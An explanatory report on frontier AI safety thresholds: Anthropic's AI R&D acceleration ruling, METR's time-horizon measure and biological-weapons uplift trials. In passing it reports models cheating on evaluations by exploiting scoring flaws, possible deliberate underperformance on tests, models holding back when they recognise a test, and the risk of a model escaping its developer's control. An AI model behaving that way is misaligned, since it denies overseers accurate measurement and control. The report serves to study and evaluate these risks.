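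The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, an outside reviewer of this version, calculated that one of the indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

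In the policy's example, an acceleration of 1.97 would mean 76-fold growth in a year, short of the 81-fold needed. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In the same example, that range corresponds to between 17-fold and 729-fold growth in a year.

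METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic had crossed it by November. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost from internal models, close to the tenfold boost her calculation requires. This is suggestive, though both numbers are very rough.

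In the documents for its first sale of shares, Anthropic wrote on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that this model had probably not met the threshold and did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers. Zinner points out that the two conclusions are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

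Allowing for expectations makes the threshold more useful, because benchmark scores reveal an acceleration only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts are even harder to check than scores, and METR found that Anthropic had redacted its forecasts for future models and most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. This may be true, but the redactions prevent the public from assessing the basis for the ruling.

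Some of the missing information may become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The share of research done by AI helps show whether automation caused an acceleration, but not how large it was.

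### What followed from crossing it

Under the policy, Anthropic will pursue ambitious security research at this threshold. It will also keep complete logs of important development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It will test Claude's behaviour systematically and look for ways around its own safeguards, and it must be more effective at finding them than the outsiders it pays rewards to for the same work.

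Anthropic had already begun some of this work. It had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company met its goal for testing safeguards. Crossing the threshold therefore changed less than its place in the policy might suggest.

None of these measures requires slower development, but Anthropic does promise to delay, if necessary, in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model above the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risks, or until it lost its lead. The second is when every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic has not yet matched their protections. Both promises depend on information about competitors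 that Anthropic may well not have.

Anthropic must also get an outside review if a model is above the threshold and the company redacts important parts of its risk report. This rule applies to individual models, but Anthropic based its November ruling on models it had not yet assessed, so the ruling does not seem to trigger the review. METR had already conducted a review that was not required.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security catch up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The pause went beyond the measures Anthropic had listed for the threshold. But it does little about the danger that the threshold describes, because a company can use a model for research without releasing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, still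 rejects a general pause in development and instead proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with little human involvement.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a common test

Other developers measure the same danger differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the three main companies' policies. The table shows the parts that concern the pace of progress, with Anthropic's entry updated to July 2026.

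| Developer | How much faster | Compared with | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | 2 times | The pace expected without AI's help, and the best sustained pace before it | A year's progress, observed or expected |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | 5 times | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Several months" |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Substantially" | Historical rates | Not stated |

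OpenAI's threshold would require its models to repeatedly advance as much in about four weeks as they did from o1 to o3. In that version of its policy, OpenAI committed to halting further development once it crossed the threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's threshold calls for a particular level of security, but its wording lets the company decide what counts as "substantial".

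Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum that all three companies could accept, which is progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They argue that this matches Anthropic's doubling. A company that moves at twice the normal speed for a year makes two years' progress, one more than usual. At five times the normal speed, it makes 15 months' progress in three months, which also puts it 12 months ahead. The comparison assumes that "several months" means three and that progress in 2024 was typical of 2018–2024.

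To measure the speed, they use Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. An auditor would take a company's latest leading model and compare it with one released at least three months earlier:

speed = (new score − old score) ÷ time between releases

The company crosses the threshold if this speed is at least five times its earlier trend. The trend must come from a fixed period, because if it rose with recent progress, a company could accelerate for years without appearing to cross the threshold.

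The test has been tried on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index. Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, so the gain was 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 a year. The newer rate is 2.66 times the earlier one, well below five.

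They read these scores off a chart, so the figures are approximate. An error of one point in each difference could put the ratio between about 2.4 and 3.0, which would not change the result.

Any auditor with the scores and dates could repeat the common test, and the company's opinion of its staff's productivity would not affect the result. The test does not show whether AI caused the acceleration, but Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress may justify more safeguards whatever its cause. They acknowledge that the test can detect acceleration only after it has happened, and that a company could delay a release to stay below the threshold unless auditors could see its internal models.

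A larger problem is that the two thresholds match only if a company at twice the normal speed stops after a year. If it continued for three years, it would gain three extra years of progress without ever crossing a threshold of five. At Mythos Preview's rate of 2.66 times the earlier trend, a company would gain the extra year in Anthropic's threshold in about seven months. An auditor could fix this by adding up the progress above the trend and setting the threshold at one extra year, however long the company took to gain it.

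## METR's time horizon

The index behind Anterola and colleagues' common test has no natural unit, so few people could say what a gain of 16 points means. METR's time horizon measures capability in hours of human working time. METR introduced it in March 2025 to track progress, and later that year began using it to judge whether new models were dangerous. No law uses it as a threshold. For much of 2026, the strongest models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably.

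### From timed tasks to a curve

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes about eight hours. Software checks each solution.

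METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. For the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, from people with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.

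Next, the model attempts the tasks, with software that lets it run commands and use tools. METR now has the model attempt each task six times. METR's staff look for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct the results. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

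ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × (log2 h − log2 t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and the fit determines h and β. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50 per cent, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope, β, measures how quickly the chance of success falls with each doubling of task length. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two has the same effect in the formula as going from four to eight.

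Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. To find its 80 per cent horizon, set p to 0.8. The left-hand side is then ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 1.386, and the task must be shorter than 4 hours by

1.386 ÷ 0.6 = 2.31 doublings

Halving 240 minutes 2.31 times gives 240 ÷ 2^2.31, or about 48 minutes. A different slope changes this figure a great deal, even though the 50 per cent horizon stays at 4 hours:

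| Slope per doubling | 80% horizon | Chance of success on a 1-hour task | Chance of success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 83 minutes | 86% | 29% |
| 0.6 | 48 minutes | 77% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 22 minutes | 69% | 40% |

The model with the flattest slope is the least dependable on short tasks and the most likely to succeed on long ones. Which of the three models is most capable depends on the purpose. Someone who hands over work without checking it would prefer the first, while a regulator concerned about rare feats might worry more about the third.

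A 50 per cent horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, three attempts at a task would succeed at least once 87.5 per cent of the time, but retrying would have helped GPT-5 only on the tasks with mixed results.

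### From research to risk assessments

The original study found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. This trend made the measure famous. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart of this trend helped build support for slowing AI development, including from Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

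METR used the measure to assess risks from GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, and again with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. It used horizon levels below which it considered certain catastrophic risks unlikely. It was mainly concerned about a model escaping its developer's control. That would probably take a long project with many steps, and a model that fails half the time on two-hour tasks is unlikely to manage weeks of such work.

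A short time horizon is evidence that a model is not yet dangerous in this way. A long horizon does not show that the model is dangerous, because it might be able to do a month's programming but have no tendency to misuse that ability. Once a model's horizon passes the chosen level, an evaluator needs another reason to think the model is safe.

The measured horizon must also not be too low, which could happen if a model underperforms on purpose or testers fail to draw out its best work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two precautions METR took with GPT-5. An AI-assisted review of the model's reasoning suggested that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. This precaution depends on the developer answering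 truthfully.

METR also considered models that might soon follow GPT-5, which matters because horizons grow quickly. If they double every four months, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would become about six and a half hours in half a year, so a level set only slightly above it would soon be useless.

### Who uses a horizon as a trigger

METR used its levels to guide its own judgement, and they gave it no power to stop a release. The numerical triggers in US and EU laws and bills are mostly based on compute and money. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lets the Commission consider autonomy and benchmark results when it designates a model, so officials could use a horizon as evidence. The American SAFE bill would let a government centre choose how to measure capability growth, and the centre could also choose horizons.

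Both California and the EU leave room for companies to adopt a time-horizon threshold. According to passages quoted in METR's survey of company policies, SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the EU code of practice asks for measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would seem to fit either rule.

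The leading companies define their thresholds for AI research by the speed of progress or the replacement of staff, not by a time horizon, although this is the area where a horizon would be most natural. Anthropic came closest to using one with its 2023 autonomy test, a set of 2-to-8-hour tasks, which it demoted to a checkpoint a year later.

Governments mostly cite the measure as evidence of where AI is heading. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the chart as a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*, but a citation in that report doesn't oblige developers to do anything.

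### When the tasks became too short

Most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less, and by late 2025 models could do many of them. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones, raising the total from 170 to 228. The new estimates also showed faster progress. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with roughly threefold a year before 2024.

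The longer tasks helped at first. On the old set, METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. With the new one it was 2.7 to 10.4 hours. But Claude Opus 4.6 appeared within days of the new task set, and its interval was much wider, as the figures from METR's data file in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* show:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
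|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Suppose a law required extra safeguards at a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours. The best estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, but the interval includes 40, so neither the developer nor the regulator could show with much confidence whether the model had reached the threshold. METR first published an estimate of 14.5 hours, then lowered it after correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Cotra (2026), who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* after joining METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

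The choice between 50 and 80 per cent would matter too. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon grew about 2.4-fold and the 80 per cent horizon only 1.4-fold. The ratio between the two horizons implies that the slope of the fitted curve fell from about 0.54 to 0.41. Some of this flattening may be an artefact. METR (2026) explains that a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50 per cent horizon and lowers the 80 per cent one. For recent models, other reasonable curves lowered the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent and raised the 80 per cent horizon by up to 100 per cent. If both maximum changes applied to Opus 4.6, its horizons would be 7.8 hours at 50 per cent and 2 hours 20 minutes at 80 per cent.

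By early 2026, METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) described even the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then added no more models to that chart for months, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no measurement. A rule based on the horizon would have had no current figure for the models it was meant to cover.

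METR resumed on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The original study projected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027.

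So METR can again produce a figure for the best public models, but it is unclear how long it can continue. Timing several experts on a task that takes each of them a month would be extremely expensive, and by the time METR had enough results, developers might well have released more capable models.

### Whose hours, and which work

A model's time horizon depends heavily on whom METR timed. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A job that takes a contractor 4 hours might take a maintainer 13 to 48 minutes. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better. METR accepts this and advises readers to interpret the horizon in terms of a new employee or freelancer who knows little about the project.

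For 21 of the 169 tasks in the original study, about 12 per cent, nobody produced a usable time, so METR relied on an expert's estimate or similar evidence. Nguyen and Fithian put the share at 29 per cent in the larger set. Cotra says such estimates are more common among the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

The times also leave out people who gave up or failed. Had they continued, they would presumably have taken longer than those who succeeded, so the published times make some tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that counting the failures raises models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling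 time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The blogger has not tested whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also bias the results, and has asked METR for the data.

Kwa and colleagues had made a similar point in their defence. If the long tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too high, but the growth from one model to the next will look much the same. That is a good answer for a forecaster but does little for a regulator, whose threshold would be a specific horizon length. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error moves the date on which models cross a fixed threshold by more than four months.

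The small number of long tasks causes a related problem. About 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and before the November update none was longer than 30 hours. If the few long tasks are mostly about machine learning, a model good at machine learning will get a long horizon. METR says its confidence intervals, often a factor of two in each direction, already include this uncertainty.

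Nguyen and Fithian also question the shape of the curve. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with human time, and found almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, METR's assumption held up fairly well, and they do not dispute the exponential growth. Thresholds are better set outside the 2-to-30-minute range, because within it a small improvement could take a model from far below the limit to far above it.

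The objection most relevant to safety is that the tasks are too tidy. They come with clear instructions and an automatic check, while most work involves other people, unstated requirements and results that someone has to judge. METR does not claim that an AI with an 8-hour horizon could do anybody's job. In the original study, models did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, though they improved at a similar rate on both. Later work by METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does. METR also found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, though the horizons themselves were very different, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

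The November update tested some of this directly. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are nonetheless improving at this task, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI found a similar gap between METR's original tasks and real work that its employees had assigned.

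People disagree about what the gap means. Developers train models by reinforcement learning on work that a computer can check, so progress there may not carry over to choosing a good research direction. If it does not, a week-long horizon overstates how close AI is to running a research laboratory. But some dangerous work is also easy to check. An attacker knows at once whether a break-in has succeeded, so performance on tidy software tasks may be a fairly good proxy for the ability to carry one out.

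### METR's ties to the companies

METR asks the public for donations. It said in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. METR also says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it free access to models and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. Running long tasks many times uses a lot of tokens, so this support is substantial, and a company could presumably withdraw it.

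People also move between METR and AI companies. METR hired the economist Tom Cunningham, whose previous job was as a data scientist at OpenAI, and Daniel Ziegler, a co-author of the original study, had moved to Anthropic by the time it appeared. METR both advises companies on their frontier safety frameworks and assesses the risks of their models. It is also a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute and a technical adviser to the EU's AI Office.

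The terms of access limit what METR can publish. Anthropic could redact anything not already public from METR's October 2026 assessment of the company. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it used that right, so outsiders know how much of the evidence is missing.

The time horizons of public models are less exposed to this kind of pressure. METR can test a released model without the developer's permission, and it publishes its results and analysis code, so Nguyen and Fithian could recalculate the horizons. However, about 85 per cent of the tasks are private, so outsiders can reanalyse METR's data but cannot run most of the tests themselves.

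## Tests for help with biological weapons

METR can test a program that a model has written by running it, but nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon by letting them try. Developers use exams, written plans and harmless laboratory tasks instead. Although these provide weak evidence, the results led both Anthropic and OpenAI to put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025. Neither company had shown that its model was dangerous.

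### From a sentence to evidence

Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-1, concerns models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophe. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering is its example of a basic background. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapon. Anterola and colleagues set the main companies' wording side by side:

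| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Help with new weapons (reworded in May 2026) |
| OpenAI | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the technical work without people |
| Google DeepMind | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | None published |

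This wording does not define how much help is significant, and it is not obvious what to compare the help with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date is important because if a company compared each new model with the previous one, every step might look small, and its models could go from useless to very dangerous without crossing the threshold.

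Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a chain of stages, from planning through laboratory work to delivery, all of which must succeed. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 20 per cent chance of getting the planning right and a 10 per cent chance at each of three later stages:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000

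A model that raises the chance of success at the first stage to 80 per cent raises the overall chance to one in 1,250. If it also doubles the chance at each later stage, the overall chance rises to about one in 156, 32 times the original. Modest practical help at every stage can therefore matter more than an excellent answer to a planning question.

Most existing tests cover planning and knowledge of laboratory methods, and developers have no agreed tests for the last stages. Deliberate biological attacks are also so rare that researchers have to rely on expert judgement to estimate probabilities and cannot check those estimates against experience. For hacking, they can use records of real break-ins to estimate roughly how often attackers succeed.

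Specialised biological design tools raise a separate worry because they could improve the weapon itself as well as a novice's knowledge. The 2023 executive order set a lower compute threshold for biological models, which covered some of these tools while the order was in force.

### What the exams measure

Written questions are the cheapest test to run. OpenAI built a set of long-form questions about biological threats with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, but models now score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Even a perfect score would not show whether a novice could act on the answers.

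SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the Center for AI Safety made a harder test, the Virology Capabilities Test, to measure tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that virologists usually pick up in the laboratory. Its multiple-choice questions include images, and their answers are meant to be impossible to find online. The test's makers, quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, report that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic considers a model's score notable if it reaches that level.

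Leading models passed the experts' score long ago. Anterola and colleagues put GPT-4o at about 30 per cent and Claude Opus 4 at about 35 per cent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports scores of 47 per cent for that model, 50 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 57.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. Beating the experts was evidently not enough to cross a company's threshold, since GPT-4o outscored them and still ranked below OpenAI's "High" level.

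The expert score is a poor threshold for judging whether a model is dangerous. Virologists who answer a fifth of the questions correctly can still run a laboratory, where they have time to repeat experiments and ask colleagues. Even if a model answers half the questions correctly, a novice may be unable to carry out its advice.

Anthropic also gives models two longer virology tasks, developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, and regards an overall score above 0.80 as notable. Opus 4.8 scored 0.77 on one and 0.89 on the other, so whether its performance counts as notable depends on the task. Automatic grading can be a bigger problem. In a test of whether models can get past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and the generally stronger Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic, which does not base threshold decisions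 on this test, believes its grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview.

For the higher threshold, Anthropic uses problems with unpublished answers, which models cannot have memorised. In one problem, from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, a model studies measurements of some RNA sequences, predicts how others will perform and designs better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Opus 4.8 beat the 90th-percentile human score at prediction but did not reach the 75th percentile at design. Its predictions were poor on a newer measure that covered only the best sequences. Anthropic treats success at this task as an early sign of design ability, necessary but not sufficient.

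Chemical weapons get less attention than biological ones. Anthropic ran no dedicated tests of Opus 4.8 with chemical-weapons specialists. It inferred the risk from the biology results, an organic chemistry test and the comments of specialists who had tried Mythos Preview. They had found that the earlier model summarised the literature well but was prone to careless errors that would lead to failure.

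### Uplift trials and a limit of two

Uplift trials test people using a model, rather than the model alone as exams do. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic recruited the participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute found no such trial at the six other companies it examined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

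Graders can judge whether the steps in a written plan are correct, but not whether the person who wrote it could carry them out.

Anthropic's expert uplift trials cover more of the stages and compare the scores of written laboratory protocols. An uplift of 2 means people with the model scored twice as high on average as people without it. Anthropic set 2 as its limit in advance. According to Anterola and colleagues, the result was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, released six months later. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors.

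These figures come from small samples and have no confidence intervals, so Anterola and colleagues warn that neither the rise nor the fall may be real. (A model that recognises a test may also hold back.) An invented trial shows how fragile the limit is. Suppose two groups of ten people write protocols, which graders mark out of 100. The control group averages 30 and the group with the model averages 59:

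59 ÷ 30 = 1.97

If one person in the control group had scored ten points lower, the control average would have been 29 and the uplift 2.03, over the limit.

Suppose the marks have a standard deviation of 12 points in the control group and 15 in the other. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the uplift then runs from about 1.5 to 2.6. Anthropic would need about 3,800 people in each group to show with the same confidence that an uplift of 1.97 was below 2. No company will run a trial that large, so trials can only show whether a model is above or below the limit of 2 if its uplift is far from that limit.

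An easy task makes every model look safer. If the control group averages 55 out of 100, even perfect protocols from the participants who used a model give an uplift of only 1.8, so no model can cross the limit. There is also no evidence that doubling someone's marks doubles the chance of an attack, and the stages that a protocol leaves out may be the hardest.

Research outside the AI companies has given mixed results. In a 2024 trial by RAND, an American research institute, attack plans written with the language models of the time were not significantly more viable than plans written with the internet alone. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt tasks resembling virus research in a real laboratory. Of those with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that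 was not significant. On a typical task, AI help gave an estimated uplift of a factor of about 1.4, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so even a trial of this size could not rule out either a slight hindrance or a doubling.

In another trial, by Scale AI and SecureBio, novices using language models answered biology questions about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet. This benefit was much larger than any Active Site found, which suggests that written tests overstated the practical help that mid-2025 models could give.

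Some research weakens the assumption that practical skill will remain a barrier to making biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Brent and McKelvey, who argue that current models can already guide users through difficult virus work. Other researchers have connected AI agents to smart glasses and robots that assist people at the lab bench. None of this work shows that a novice could make a weapon from start to finish.

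### Safeguards in case of doubt

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model was better than earlier ones at advising novices, and that the company's modelling suggested novices might be able to produce a dangerous virus.

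Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reported that tests could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but the company had not concluded that it had. Anthropic called the safeguards a "precautionary and provisional action" in a statement quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Its report on the safeguards described AI help with such weapons as "uncertain and not yet empirically established".

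In August 2025, OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5 as having reached its "High" threshold, though it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had. It did the same with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Google DeepMind, however, assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 as below its threshold. Part of the difference may come from how the thresholds are worded, since a company can find that a model gives good advice without finding that the advice adds expected harm on a severe scale.

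Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that applied to Opus 4, allowed ordinary safeguards only for models "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. This put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a simpler rule would require the developer to act only after someone had shown that a model was dangerous. When the developer has the burden of proof, poor tests lead to more protection, and the company has a reason to build better ones. The filters also block some harmless questions from biologists, though Anthropic can exempt users it trusts.

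The burden shifts only partly, because the company still decides how much doubt is enough. Applying the safeguards also gives the company less reason to keep measuring. Anthropic now applies its CB-1 protections by default to new models at the public frontier and, according to its Opus 4.8 system card, has therefore worked on better tests for CB-2 instead of improving those for CB-1. This is a sensible use of staff, but it leaves outsiders with little new evidence about how much the models help novices, and therefore about how strong the safeguards need to be.

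The company has applied the same caution to the higher threshold, CB-2. According to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, it introduced protections for both CB-1 and CB-2, although it judged that Claude Mythos 5 met only CB-1. The essay proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which obstacles a model removes. Decisions about models between the thresholds would then follow a published rule rather than depend only on the company's discretion.

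### The rewording of May 2026

As Anterola and colleagues recount, Anthropic acknowledged in its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that, if the wording of CB-2 was taken "at face value", Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to people developing new weapons. Anthropic called this "a very literal reading" that did not match the risk the policy was meant to address, concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the text.

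The revision took effect on 26 May, as version 3.3 of the policy. The old wording appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), and the new wording was unchanged in July's version 3.4:

| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
| Whom it helps | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
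| Possible harm | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The new threshold is lower in one respect, because the weapon need not be worse than COVID-19, but the model has to do much more. It must enable the team to complete the whole job, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that only saved an expert team months of reading might meet the old wording but would not meet the new one.

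Anthropic says the change clarifies what it had always meant. It believes its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the threshold also hold under the new wording. Two days after the change, it released Opus 4.8 and judged the model by the new wording.

There is a good case that Anthropic was correcting a poor proxy. A threshold that many ordinary models already meet cannot pick out the dangerous ones. The company disclosed the problem before fixing it, and later printed both versions side by side. It also seems to have been applying something like the new standard already. In April it had ruled that Mythos Preview did not cross CB-2 because of weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses, which are skills a team would want from a leading specialist. (This account of its reasons comes from the Opus 4.8 system card, published after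 the change.)

Anthropic also had fairly little to gain. Under both versions, its own plan for a model above CB-2 is to extend safeguards like ASL-3's to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. The plan does not include a promise to stop development, which Anthropic had dropped in February.

The less charitable reading is that Anthropic moved the threshold once its models had reached it. The company changed the wording within weeks of acknowledging that models met it, and models are much further from providing the help that the new wording requires. "Clarification" understates that change. The 2025 trials had measured how much a model helped, which fits the old wording better than the new, and the last reported uplift for Opus 4.5 was just under the limit. By then, Anthropic described ruling out the higher threshold as "less clear".

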